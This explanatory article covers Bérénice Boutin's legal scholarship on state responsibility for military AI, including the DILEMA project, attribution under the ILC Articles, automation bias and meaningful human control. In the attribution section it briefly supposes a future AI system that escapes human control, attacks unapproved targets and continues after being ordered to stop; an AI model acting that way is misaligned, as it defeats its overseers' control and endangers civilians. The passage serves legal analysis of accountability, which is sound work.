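# Bérénice Boutin on legal responsibility for military AI

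## Boutin, the DILEMA project and the law of state responsibility

Bérénice Boutin is a senior researcher in international law at the T.M.C. Asser Institute in The Hague, where she coordinates research on disruptive technologies in peace and security. Her main subject in recent years has been state responsibility for military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). The rules on state responsibility determine when a state is answerable for a breach of international law and what it must then do. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin (2022) argues that the existing rules can cover harm done with military AI, because people decided to develop, buy and deploy the system even where the soldier operating it had little influence on the outcome. She also argues that states must build their legal obligations into these systems before using them,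 and that a state that fails to do so can be responsible even before anyone is harmed.

When Boutin wrote, most legal scholarship on military AI dealt with "killer robots". Lawyers asked whether such weapons could comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, and whether they would open a responsibility gap, where nobody can properly be held responsible for harm. Those who worried about a gap mostly had individuals in mind, such as the operator, the commander or the programmer. Several authors had touched on state responsibility, but Boutin found no extended analysis of how its rules apply to military AI.

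### From joint operations to military AI

Boutin came to military AI through earlier work on how responsibility is divided among states that fight or keep the peace together. According to the Asser Institute's profile *Dr Berenice Boutin*, she received her doctorate from the University of Amsterdam in 2015 with a thesis on the role of control in allocating responsibility in collaborative military operations. André Nollkaemper supervised the thesis within SHARES, a research project on shared responsibility in international law.

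One case she wrote about in those years illustrates the problem. In July 1995, Dutch peacekeepers serving under the United Nations at Srebrenica sent Bosnian Muslim men out of their compound, and Bosnian Serb forces killed them. The Netherlands maintained that the peacekeepers' conduct was attributable to the UN. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands responsible because it had effective control over what its troops did. The troops were formally under UN command, but in practice the Dutch government had a large say in the decisions that mattered. Boutin returned to the point in a 2017 article subtitled "a causal analysis of effective control", and her later work on AI also looks past formal positions to real influence. An operator who has to approve a machine's recommendation, for example, may have formal authority over the decision but very little real influence on it.

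Boutin turned to technology in 2018, when the Gerda Henkel Stiftung, a German research foundation, funded her two-year project (2018–2019) on what increasingly autonomous military technologies imply for state responsibility. She published on shared responsibility for cyber operations in 2019, followed by a background paper mapping the issues of state responsibility and military AI in 2020 and a briefing paper on autonomous weapons in 2021 for the committee that advises the Dutch government on public international law. The 2022 article, printed in the *Leiden Journal of International Law* in 2023, brings this work together. Its last part reflects her older interest in partners and coalitions. It covers derived responsibility, which a state bears when it fails in its own duties with regard to the conduct of another state or a private actor.

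### The DILEMA project

Boutin wrote the article while leading DILEMA, short for Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence. The Dutch Research Council funded the project through its programme for responsible innovation. According to the Asser Institute's *News and updates* page, the grant was €615,000 and the council funded four other projects in the same call. Work began on 1 September 2020 and, according to the institute's page *Designing International Law and Ethics into Military AI (DILEMA)*, ended on 31 December 2024.

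The project's central concern was human agency, meaning a person's real capacity to judge, decide and influence the outcome, rather than a formal power to approve. When DILEMA started, the Asser Institute described its main question as how to ensure that military AI supports the critical judgement of soldiers and never replaces it. The project would examine why humans must stay involved in certain military functions, where between planning and attack their involvement matters most, above all for legal compliance and accountability, and how engineers can secure that involvement technically. The last question explains the word "designing" in the project's name. The project planned to end with policy recommendations, technical standards and testing protocols, and the protocols required technical as well as legal expertise.

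The DILEMA team came from several disciplines. The Asser Institute's *Project Team* page lists specialists in international and military law, among them Marten Zwanenburg, Magdalena Pacholska, Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Woodcock; a philosopher of technology, Sadjad Soltanzadeh; a computer scientist, Tomasz Żurek; and Tom van Engers, a professor of legal knowledge management who also worked at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research. The outside partners were a more unusual mix, including the Dutch Ministry of Defence, NATO's Office of Legal Affairs, the defence manufacturer Thales Nederland and PAX, a Dutch peace organisation.

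The project's output divided along similar lines. The Asser Institute's *Publications* list includes Soltanzadeh's philosophical account of agency, Pacholska's study of state responsibility and the rule against attacking civilians, and several attempts by Żurek, van Engers and their co-authors to model the law of armed conflict in a form that a computer can process. One of these attempts dealt with proportionality, the rule that forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The project also produced two doctoral theses. Klonowska's *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026) is about AI decision-support systems under IHL, and Woodcock's *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026) is about how people and learning machines act together in war.

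*Legal, Ethical, and Technical Dilemmas in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Boutin, Woodcock and Soltanzadeh, 2026) is the project's closing publication, a 347-page open-access volume from T.M.C. Asser Press. Its thirteen chapters are grouped into four parts: concepts, legal and ethical challenges, technical approaches, and governance. The opening chapter, *The DILEMA Project: Bridging Disciplines to Address Military AI Challenges*, introduces the project. Other chapters cover topics including legal reviews of large language models (the technology behind chatbots), the representation of IHL rules in software, and who is responsible when an AI system's failure falls between negligence and malfunction. According to the publisher's description, the editors conclude that military AI needs new governance mechanisms, technical design informed by ethics, robust compliance frameworks, and clearly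 stated limits on its use.

The contributors differ in their views of the project's vocabulary. Klonowska and Woodcock's chapter criticises the common framing of the debate as a contest over whether humans or machines perform better. According to the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), they argue that the usual measures of speed and accuracy raise misleading expectations, because AI changes how people carry out targeting rather than simply taking over a fixed task. Bächle (2026), in *The AI Augmented Super Soldier*, goes further and calls responsibility, control and accountability a "reassuring foundation" that is often at odds with how humans and machines interact. This criticism is awkward for lawyers because the law of state responsibility is built on such concepts.

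### Attribution, breach and the consequences

The standard statement of the law of state responsibility is a set of articles that the International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The ILC Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty.

Under the ILC Articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches an obligation that binds it under a treaty or custom. Attribution is the legal step that treats an act or omission of a person or body as the state's own. A state can act only through people, so attribution starts with state organs, the people and bodies that belong to the state, such as soldiers, commanders and ministries. The Articles do not contain the obligations themselves, which for military AI come mostly from IHL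 and human rights law.

A recent attack illustrates the two elements. On 6 July 2026 a group of Russian drones attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that AI guided the drones and their operators had no control over them. Their developers had trained them to target fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded close to people running for shelter, killing three of them, aged 19, 41 and 48.

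Attribution seems simple at first because members of Russia's armed forces are state organs, so if they launched the drones, the launch was an act of Russia. Boutin thinks attribution needs more argument when a machine acts without its operator, although she also concludes that the conduct is attributable to the state. Breach is a separate question. IHL requires an attacker to aim only at military objectives (distinction) and to do everything feasible to verify that a target is one (precautions). Fuel at a petrol station may supply an army or a bus company, and software cannot determine which merely by recognising a canister. Moffett thinks treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime.

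The three deaths do not settle whether Russia is responsible, because damage is not one of the two elements of state responsibility. Boutin points out that a state can be responsible although nobody has suffered injury, and that it can cause damage without being responsible if it broke no rule. Sending the drone out to hunt for canisters could have been a breach even if it had blown up in an empty street. But a state is not in breach merely because its drone strays from a lawful and careful attack. Boutin's case for duties at the design stage depends on responsibility being possible without injury, since there is usually no victim yet at that stage.

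The law also does not generally require that anyone intended the breach or was at fault, which is why lawyers call state responsibility "objective". Particular obligations can be exceptions. Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group, and a state that assists another state's wrongful act is responsible only if it knew what it was assisting.

Once both elements are present, the responsible state has three duties. It must stop the wrongful conduct if it is continuing (cessation). It must give assurances and guarantees of non-repetition where circumstances require. It must also make full reparation for the injury by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or, where neither is enough, giving satisfaction, such as an apology. For AI, Boutin emphasises the first two duties. This makes practical sense because, unlike a soldier's one-off mistake, a fault in a recognition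 model recurs on every drone that carries it. Compensation for one strike would leave the model in service, while a duty of cessation and non-repetition could oblige the state to withdraw or retrain it.

To hold a commander criminally responsible for a war crime, a court has to establish what the commander did and with what state of mind, and it can impose a prison sentence. AI makes the mental element harder to prove. As far as Moffett's account shows, nobody meant to kill the three people in Zaporizhzhia, so a prosecutor would have to base the case on the decision to release drones against canisters in a city. Holding Russia responsible doesn't require proof of any individual's state of mind, unless the obligation in question includes a mental element.

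Some scholars find state responsibility unsatisfactory for autonomous weapons, while others consider it preferable to individual liability. Boutin does not choose between them, because the two apply concurrently and complement each other. Holding either the state or a commander responsible does not clear the other. She includes the state because people develop, regulate and deploy military AI within state structures, which the trial of one operator would not address.

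Boutin's account addresses who is responsible in law. A state can be fully responsible under it and still never face a judge, because the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Boutin's colleague León Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees the same kind of gap in the current proposals for regulating autonomous weapons. In the Asser Institute's notice *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), he calls for closing the legal enforcement gap that arises when a weapon operates without human control.

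### Why "military AI" and not only autonomous weapons

The Zaporizhzhia drones are close to a textbook autonomous weapon system, one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Boutin regards this category as too narrow. Much of the AI that armies use does not fire anything. A large part of it is decision-support software, which analyses data and recommends, for instance, targets, while a human formally decides. The Israeli military's targeting platforms, Lavender and Gospel, are examples. On the usual definition they are not autonomous weapons, since a person approves each strike. *AI: Seek and Destroy* (Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli, 2026) reports that human oversight of such platforms often amounts to a few seconds of rubber-stamping.

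Boutin gives examples of several military uses of AI. Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, uses machine learning to extract usable intelligence from drone footage, a tedious job for human analysts. The Maritime Mine Countermeasures programme aims to develop an unmanned underwater system that finds, identifies and neutralises naval mines, so that sailors need not go near them. Project Convergence, another US programme, links drones to algorithms that use their reconnaissance data to update digital maps, identify and rank possible targets, match each threat with the best weapon and send the targeting data to fire control systems. Boutin also mentions medical triage, detention decisions and identifying the dead as possible uses.

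Boutin groups these functions in one wide category because they overlap. Surveillance software may produce data that later informs a targeting decision, so there is no clean line between "lethal" and "non-lethal" AI. If the decisive error occurred before the weapon was used, a lawyer who looks only at the weapon will miss it. Mitt Regan of Georgetown University has since argued similarly that the usual focus on the final moments of targeting is too narrow, because people and decision-support tools interact at many earlier stages (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War*, 2026). Military use of AI has also broadened. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, describe its use in intelligence, surveillance, targeting and logistics by armed forces worldwide.

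The term "military AI" has the drawback of covering very different systems. Boutin distinguishes two ways of building AI. In rule-based systems, programmers write each instruction, so the results are predictable and explainable. In machine learning, the system finds patterns in large sets of data, and often neither its developers nor its users can explain what it produces. A mine-hunting vehicle, an air defence battery that follows fixed rules and a program that ranks people as targets fail in different ways and give their operators very different amounts of control, so a legal argument that fits one may not fit another. Boutin accepts this in her discussion of attribution, where she sorts systems by how far the operator actually influences the outcome, whatever they are called.

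## Whose conduct counts when a military AI system breaks the law

The operator's influence matters to Boutin because she thinks attribution depends on what a human being did. She starts from the International Law Commission's remark that a state "cannot act of itself". In its commentary to the ILC Articles, the Commission describes acts of the state as acts of persons, individuals or agents. It also mentions companies and other collective bodies, but these consist of human beings too. Boutin concludes that the law of state responsibility recognises only human conduct, so a state cannot be responsible for a harmful event that does not result from a person's act or omission.

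She then adds that the human act or omission must have caused the breach or contributed to it, though she says only that this "can be argued". The ILC Articles do not state this condition explicitly, and they define conduct only as consisting of acts and omissions. Usually nobody needs a fuller definition because the conduct is obvious, as when a soldier shoots a prisoner.

With AI, it can be less obvious whose conduct counts. A system may process more data than any person could take in, and too quickly for anyone to check, so the person who formally supervises it has no meaningful capacity to change the result. Boutin argues that attribution may then have no basis in the operator's conduct. It can still be based on the conduct of the people who decided to develop, buy or deploy the system, or who set the limits within which it works. Her example is a decision to adopt or deploy a system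 without verifying that it is reliable, which can contribute directly to violations on the battlefield. The breach is therefore attributable to the state under Article 4 of the ILC Articles, which covers state organs such as commanders and ministries, but on the basis of their decisions rather than the operator's conduct.

Boutin also lists developers among the people whose conduct can count, but their conduct is harder to attribute to the state because many work for private companies and so are not state organs. Unless the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, attribution has to rest on the ministry's decision to buy the product.

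### From direct control to a machine agent

Boutin distinguishes four scenarios. The simplest is direct control by the operator, such as when a soldier uses object recognition as a visual aid while also seeing the scene with their own eyes. The soldier's acts and omissions contribute directly to the outcome, and Article 4 makes them acts of the state.

An air defence system in automatic mode is different because, once activated, it identifies incoming threats and fires at them within limited parameters. The operator may be able to abort, but has little time and little knowledge of the situation, and Boutin regards this influence as meaningless. She bases attribution on the decisions to deploy the system, activate it and set its parameters. Article 4 still applies, this time to military or political decision-makers.

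Supervised recommendation is a grey area between these two. Software collects data from several sensors and suggests targets, and the operator decides whether to attack. If the operator really weighs the suggestion, the operator's act can be the basis for attribution. Often the approval is superficial, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without properly assessing it. In that case, Boutin finds it more convincing to base attribution on the organs that adopted the system, since they could inquire into its limits and risks and decide where to use it and under how much human control. Both approaches rely on Article 4. Boutin had already based attribution for supervised systems on that article in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), but there she described the problem as the operator lacking sufficient control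 over the conduct. A year later, she asked whether the operator's part amounts to human conduct at all.

Her last, speculative scenario is that future AI might be independent, perhaps even sentient, and act beyond human control, so that its link to any human decision would be too weak a basis for attribution. A lawyer could then treat the AI itself as an agent of the state under Article 8, which covers those who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Boutin adds that Article 7 could be relevant, because it makes a state responsible even when an organ or agent exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.

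Boutin distrusts this solution, although it would solve the problem of attribution, because it implies that AI systems can and should count as independent agents with a degree of subjectivity. This supports the idea that they could have moral agency or legal personality, which she considers highly debatable. She would rather preserve the role of humans, both in the law of state responsibility and in the use of the technology.

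Article 8 also raises a technical difficulty that she leaves aside. It requires instructions, direction or control, but the machine in this scenario has escaped control. Attribution would have to rest on the original instructions, and it is doubtful that they would cover what the machine did afterwards. The text of Article 7 covers organs and those whom the state has empowered to exercise governmental authority, so it would help with a machine that acted against its instructions only if the machine had that kind of official status.

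### An invented strike

In this invented case, an army fighting in a city uses a program that combines phone records with drone footage and recommends buildings to strike. One night it marks a block of flats as an enemy command post. A lieutenant receives an address, an aerial image and a confidence score of 87 per cent, and has fifteen seconds to approve the strike. She approves, but the command post moved out a week earlier, and the missile kills nine civilians.

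This is a supervised recommendation. The lieutenant could have refused it, but nothing she knew gave her a reason to. On Boutin's approach, the stronger basis for attribution is the conduct of the officers and officials who adopted the program, set the fifteen-second limit and allowed its use against residential buildings. If none of them checked how quickly the phone data went out of date, that omission helped cause the deaths.

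Suppose instead that the lieutenant has an hour and a live view of the building, and the software only highlights vehicles. If she watches families going in and out and orders the strike anyway, her own act is enough. Now suppose the system doesn't need her approval. A colonel switches it on for the whole district until dawn, and it launches missiles by itself unless she presses a cancel button within three seconds. Her failure to press it explains very little of what happened. The colonel's order and the limits he set or failed to set explain much more. The speculative scenario would arise only if the system began attacking kinds of target that nobody had approved and carried on after the colonel had ordered it to stop.

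The same state is involved in each case, but a claimant would have to describe a different person's conduct and find different evidence. A video recording may be enough to prove the conduct of the lieutenant who saw the families. For the fifteen-second approval, Boutin's approach could require test results, procurement files and internal orders, which armies tend to keep secret.

### Whether attribution needs a causal link

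Several lawyers think most of this work is unnecessary. Geiss (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a paper for a UN expert meeting, argues that if a member of the armed forces decides to send a robot on a combat mission, everything the robot does there is attributable to that person's state. Boutin also counts the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and Human Rights Watch among those who find attribution straightforward. On their view, whatever the armed forces do in their official capacity is an act of the state, whether or not they use AI.

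Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, published online two weeks after Boutin's article, disputes the causal condition. She relies on the Commission's commentary, which bases attribution on criteria set by international law and not on the mere recognition of factual causality. A commander who fields an autonomous weapon is an organ of the state under Article 4, and under Article 7 it does not matter whether the commander exceeded orders. Pacholska considers this enough for attribution, without proof of a causal link between the commander's act and the harm.

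Against the straightforward view, Boutin argues that a rule about the conduct of state organs presupposes conduct, and that with AI the difficulty is whether any human conduct exists. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a machine's output as official conduct without further thought, but a weaker one to Pacholska, whom Boutin does not address. Pacholska accepts that, as the law stands, only human conduct can lead to attribution, and she finds that conduct in the commander's decision to use the weapon. Geiss's conclusion also depends on humans deciding on deployment. All three would therefore agree about the colonel in the invented case.

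They would disagree about the lieutenant who had fifteen seconds, and the simpler view is more convincing here. She approved the attack in her official capacity as a member of the armed forces, and her approval was a cause in the ordinary sense because the missile would not have launched without it. She lacked a basis for judging the target. That affects how much she should be blamed and may affect whether the attack was lawful, but it is hard to see why it would mean that her approval was not conduct at all. Boutin's doubt is more convincing where the operator had only a cancel button and no real chance to use it.

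Boutin developed the causal condition before she turned to AI. In her doctoral thesis, *The role of control in allocating international responsibility in collaborative military operations* (2015), she argued that a state or an international organisation can be responsible when its exercise of control, or its failure to exercise control, is a cause of the wrongful conduct. In *Attribution of Conduct in International Military Operations* (2017) she applied this to "effective control", the test for attributing the conduct of troops whom a state has placed at the disposal of an international organisation. (The test comes from Article 7 of the ILC's separate articles on international organisations, not the Article 7 discussed above.) Boutin understood effective control as causally proximate control over the conduct. She also argued that control at the strategic level, far from the soldier on the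 ground, can be linked to certain kinds of harm, which anticipates her later shift in focus from operators to decision-makers.

The 2017 article does rely on causation, but for a different purpose. In a case like Srebrenica, nobody doubted that the peacekeepers had acted, and the question was whom to attribute those acts to. The rule Boutin was interpreting also made control the test, whereas Article 4 treats a soldier's official acts as acts of the state because of who the soldier is. Reading a causal condition into Article 4 therefore requires an argument beyond the premise that states act only through human beings.

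In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (2026), Zigane likewise attributes AI-assisted hostilities by the Israeli, Russian and Ukrainian armed forces to their states under Article 4, with no causal step. Zigane finds attribution harder when armed groups use AI with a state's backing, because Article 8 then requires the state to have exercised control. The International Court of Justice requires effective control over the operation in which the violations occurred, which Zigane argues is extremely hard to prove when algorithms are opaque and human control is weaker. Zigane therefore prefers the looser test of "overall control", which requires only that the state helped to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions. The Court declined to adopt that test for state responsibility in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, so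 a loss of human control still complicates attribution under Article 8.

The dispute over Article 4 will seldom change which state has to answer. One attack on civilians that Pacholska mentions is the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988. The crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis air defence system, mistook the airliner for a fighter, and 290 people died. Because the ship was American, Iran did not need a theory of human conduct to know which state to sue. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction and in 1996 agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting fault.

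The choice of theory could matter more for proof. If attribution requires a causal link, the injured state may have to reconstruct decisions made years earlier inside another state's ministry, and the defendant state could argue that no particular decision contributed enough. On the simpler view, the injured state need only show that the defendant's armed forces used the weapon. Requiring a causal link could therefore make states harder to hold responsible, which is an odd result for Boutin, who wants to make them answerable.

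Boutin's attention to earlier decisions is more useful once attribution is settled. If a court found that the fifteen-second limit caused the nine deaths, it could require the state to change the limit under the duties of cessation and non-repetition, without making causation a condition of attribution.

### What the attacker knew or intended

Even if attribution is as simple as Geiss and Pacholska think, it is only one of the two elements of a wrongful act. Geiss points out that some rules of international humanitarian law require fault, such as intent, recklessness or negligence, and that lawyers have not fully settled which ones do. He imagines a commander who fields a thoroughly tested and properly authorised weapon, which then unexpectedly does something the law forbids. The commander was neither malicious nor careless, and the machine has no mental states. If the rule requires fault,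 it may be impossible to establish state responsibility, even though everything the weapon did is attributable to the state.

The problem could affect even the basic prohibition on attacking civilians. Pacholska asks whether a state breaches it when its forces attack civilians by mistake. The text of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions suggests that it does, because the prohibition does not mention intent, while the Protocol's list of grave breaches does. The little existing practice suggests otherwise. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of the few bodies ever to decide on state responsibility for violations of IHL, accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property. It found no breach because the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have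 also treated the commander's intent or honest belief as relevant. Pacholska cautiously concludes that an attack based on an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the principle of distinction.

Pacholska's own example is a military base with an automated defence system. Villagers approach the base after dark, fleeing an armed group and carrying machetes for protection, and the system identifies them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they confirm hostile intent, and the commander authorises fire. If no other precaution was feasible, Pacholska thinks there was no breach, and so no responsibility. In the other version, the system fires without separate confirmation, so the state is responsible because it did not do everything feasible to verify the target. She accepts that the first result leaves a responsibility gap, but she attributes it to IHL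 itself, since the legal result would be the same whether the false information came from sentries or from software.

In the invented city strike, whether the state broke the law therefore depends largely on the fifteen seconds. If the supposed command post was not about to move and the army could have sent a drone to look again, the state failed to take a feasible precaution and the mistake does not excuse it. If it was about to move and the army had tested the program well, the state has a serious argument that it broke no rule, even though nine people died.

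Boutin recognises in a footnote that particular rules can require intent on the part of the organ through which the state acts, but she does not work out what this means for her own argument. That argument shifts the relevant conduct to the officials who adopted the program, which leaves it unclear whose state of mind counts. The lieutenant knows about the building but has never seen the program's error rate, which the officials may know without having heard of the building. The state would find it harder to plead ignorance if the law allowed a court to combine what the lieutenant and the officials knew, but Boutin does not say whether it does.

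### Whether there is "no responsibility gap"

Boutin ends her discussion of attribution by saying there is no responsibility gap "as far as state responsibility is concerned", which goes too far if taken literally. Her argument establishes that violations can be attributed to the state. Geiss's case of the tested weapon and Pacholska's case of the honest mistake both show how a state can still escape responsibility because it has breached no obligation.

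Even if Boutin's claim is only about attribution, it is hard to reconcile with her speculative scenario. There she accepts that the link to human conduct could be too weak, and she rejects the best available substitute because it would treat the machine as an agent. If she is right on both points, nothing connects the machine's conduct to the state. She could avoid this by reasoning as she does about air defence, and arguing that someone decided to field a system nobody would be able to control and that this decision contributed to whatever followed. Pacholska makes a similar argument about fully autonomous weapons, which she defines as learning systems that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework. In her view, using such a weapon is already wrongful if the commander cannot foresee that it will engage only lawful targets. Boutin does not extend her reasoning that far,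 so her claim is secure only for systems whose limits people still set.

Pacholska also suggests, only as a proposal for future law, that courts could read Article 4 as covering "organs or agents" and treat a fully autonomous weapon as an agent of the state that deploys it. She takes the word "agent" from a 1949 opinion of the International Court of Justice, which defined an agent of the UN broadly as any person through whom the organisation acts. The weapon would have no legal personality or moral agency, and the state would answer for it much as it answers for its organs. This addresses part of Boutin's worry, although it stretches a definition written for persons. Pacholska wants the change in order to be fair to commanders. She argues that as long as the state's responsibility depends on a commander's wrongful decision, the commander may face a military court when a weapon that had passed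 its legal review malfunctions. That does not quite follow, since a court martial would have to establish the commander's own guilt separately.

Boutin counts Amoroso (2017, *Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy in weapons*) among the scholars who find state responsibility unsatisfactory for autonomous weapons, and Pacholska lists him as favouring individual over collective responsibility. Boutin's answer to the invented case would not satisfy someone who wants a person to stand trial for the nine deaths. It may make a trial less likely, because the important decisions were spread over several offices and years, and the only person who can be placed at the scene is a lieutenant who had fifteen seconds to act.

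## Human agency and the limits of the operator's control

The lieutenant in the hypothetical city strike had the authority to refuse the recommendation but almost no means of judging it. Boutin's idea of human agency concerns this difference. In her 2021 paper for the Dutch advisory committee, she does not formally define agency, but she links it to "cognitive awareness" and informed decision-making. An operator who approves a strike without understanding the situation therefore exercises very little agency.

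### Agency, control, oversight and interaction

Lawyers and diplomats more often speak of meaningful human control. According to Wood (2026), whose *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* defends the use of some unsupervised weapons, Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. Moyes wanted humans to have this control over each attack. Boutin takes the phrase to mean sufficient and adequate control by the operator, but notes that people agree on little beyond the words themselves. Some apply it to the weapon as a whole, others to the selection and engagement of targets or to single attacks. It is also unclear whether the power to approve or override an attack is enough. Boutin's idea of agency suggests that it often isn't, because operators have meaningful control only if they can make an informed decision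 about using that power.

Human oversight is a looser term. A soldier who watches an air defence battery with a finger on the abort button has oversight, even if nothing on the screen helps the soldier decide when to press it. Diplomats also use the word for the role of people far from any attack. Under the US political declaration on military AI, for example, senior officials should oversee how armed forces develop and deploy it (Bode, 2025).

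The term "human-machine interaction" comes from a research field that has studied how people use computers since the 1970s, in order to design better displays and controls. It entered the weapons debate through the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, whose 2019 principles call for a certain "quality and extent" of such interaction. Boutin thinks the term spread because people recognised that technology influences decisions in ways that a simple choice between control and delegation cannot capture. The group has since changed its vocabulary again, and its 2025 draft text refers to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states found the older phrase too political.

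Boutin and Woodcock (2024), in *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*, a chapter they first circulated in 2022, keep the older phrase "meaningful human control" but find it too vague to apply. They argue that it must be clarified to support existing international law, and that it must cover military AI in general. They relate it to human agency and responsibility, and put more emphasis on what happens before deployment. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief, discusses agency in preference to control, and treats agency as distributed between humans and AI. That may describe a targeting cell well, but it would fit awkwardly with Boutin's theory of attribution, in which she requires human conduct and resists treating the machine as an agent.

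### How approval becomes superficial

Boutin begins by explaining that the system analyses data at a speed and scale no soldier can match. The soldier receives a result with very little information a person can act on, and has little time to respond. More time would help only if the soldier also had more information to examine.

Opacity makes this worse. In the University of Amsterdam's interview *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), Woodcock describes a system that was very good at telling wolves from dogs in photographs, but turned out to be relying on the snow in the background. People discovered that mistake, but most systems remain black boxes, and an accuracy rate only measures how a system performs in tests. The 87 per cent on the lieutenant's screen could depend on something equally irrelevant, and she would have no way of knowing.

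Boutin also draws on the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's theory of technological mediation, which holds that tools shape how their users relate to the world, and therefore how they make decisions. When the lieutenant first sees the block of flats, it is already labelled as a command post, so she never asks herself what it might be, and anyone walking in may look like an officer. This can happen even if she is fairly sceptical of the software. Automation bias adds to the problem, and control that was meaningful in principle becomes superficial.

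Daniele Amoroso, whom Boutin counted among the critics of state responsibility as a solution for autonomous weapons, agrees with much of this analysis. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that time pressure, cognitive limits and opacity together marginalise human agency, even where people formally keep authority over the use of force. They therefore extend the requirement of meaningful human control to decision-support systems.

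### Evidence on automation bias

Boutin relies on two policy reports for automation bias. Experimental results are more mixed. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who took the same test in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

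Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an adversary's from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds with a limit of either ten or seven seconds. They gave a first answer in each round. In most rounds, they then received advice from what the researchers described as an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they presented the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

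The researchers measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials counted (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). These totals include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and skill in the practice rounds, they estimated the probability of following that advice at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

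The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, much more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures probably exaggerate distrust. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the advice confirmed a correct first answer and there was nothing to change. Rejecting correct advice can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues write that the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner before the crew overrode it.

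The difference between the groups suggests that automation bias varies among people who work with machines. The cadets were also more responsive to evidence of reliability, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested. Training is a plausible explanation, but the study cannot prove it, and cadets taking a survey may behave differently from officers in combat. The study also did not test errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system gave no alert.

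Participants could see the evidence for themselves but the lieutenant could not, and this is the most important detail for Boutin's argument. Even an officer with no automation bias would have had no basis for refusing the strike, so Boutin's case for looking beyond the operator doesn't depend on how common the bias is. Better software may even make checking less likely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

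Research outside the armed forces also suggests that the setting matters. Among the experiments collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks suited to their field. When studies with similar conditions did find the bias, the evidence was much weaker than in studies that used, for instance, paid online workers with no stake in the result.

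Kahn and colleagues also think the reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to review Lavender's targets were probably wrong. They think the system's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, Lavender is a weaker example of rubber-stamping but a better example of Boutin's wider point, because the decisive human choice was which confidence threshold to accept.

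### Making the critical decisions earlier

In Boutin's view, operators "cannot be expected to meaningfully control or supervise complex data-driven systems". She concludes that some critical human decision-making might have to move to conception, testing, acquisition and deployment. Developers can design an interface that reduces automation bias and makes results easier to explain. A ministry buying a system can test how well people work with it. Commanders can assess its reliability before deploying it, ask for technical specifications and monitor its performance.

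Some of these earlier decisions would restore some of the operator's agency. If the lieutenant's screen had shown that the phone data were a week old, she would have had a reason to hesitate. Others would replace the operator's judgement. Boutin expects that direct human judgement might become obsolete where speed and complexity make meaningful control impossible, which is hard to reconcile with DILEMA's aim of supporting soldiers' judgement and never replacing it. In her paper, she does not explain how to decide which systems should support the operator's judgement and which may operate without it.

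IHL limits how far the second option can go. Commanders must assess proportionality for each attack. The duty to take precautions includes calling off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. An engineer cannot know two years in advance that thirty people will be sheltering in a cellar on a particular night. Woodcock says in the Amsterdam interview that these assessments are more than a mathematical formula and that commanders need space to hesitate, which the speed of AI can take away. A policy note from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, HCSS (2025), likewise warns that decision-support tools may reduce proportionality to a numerical calculation.

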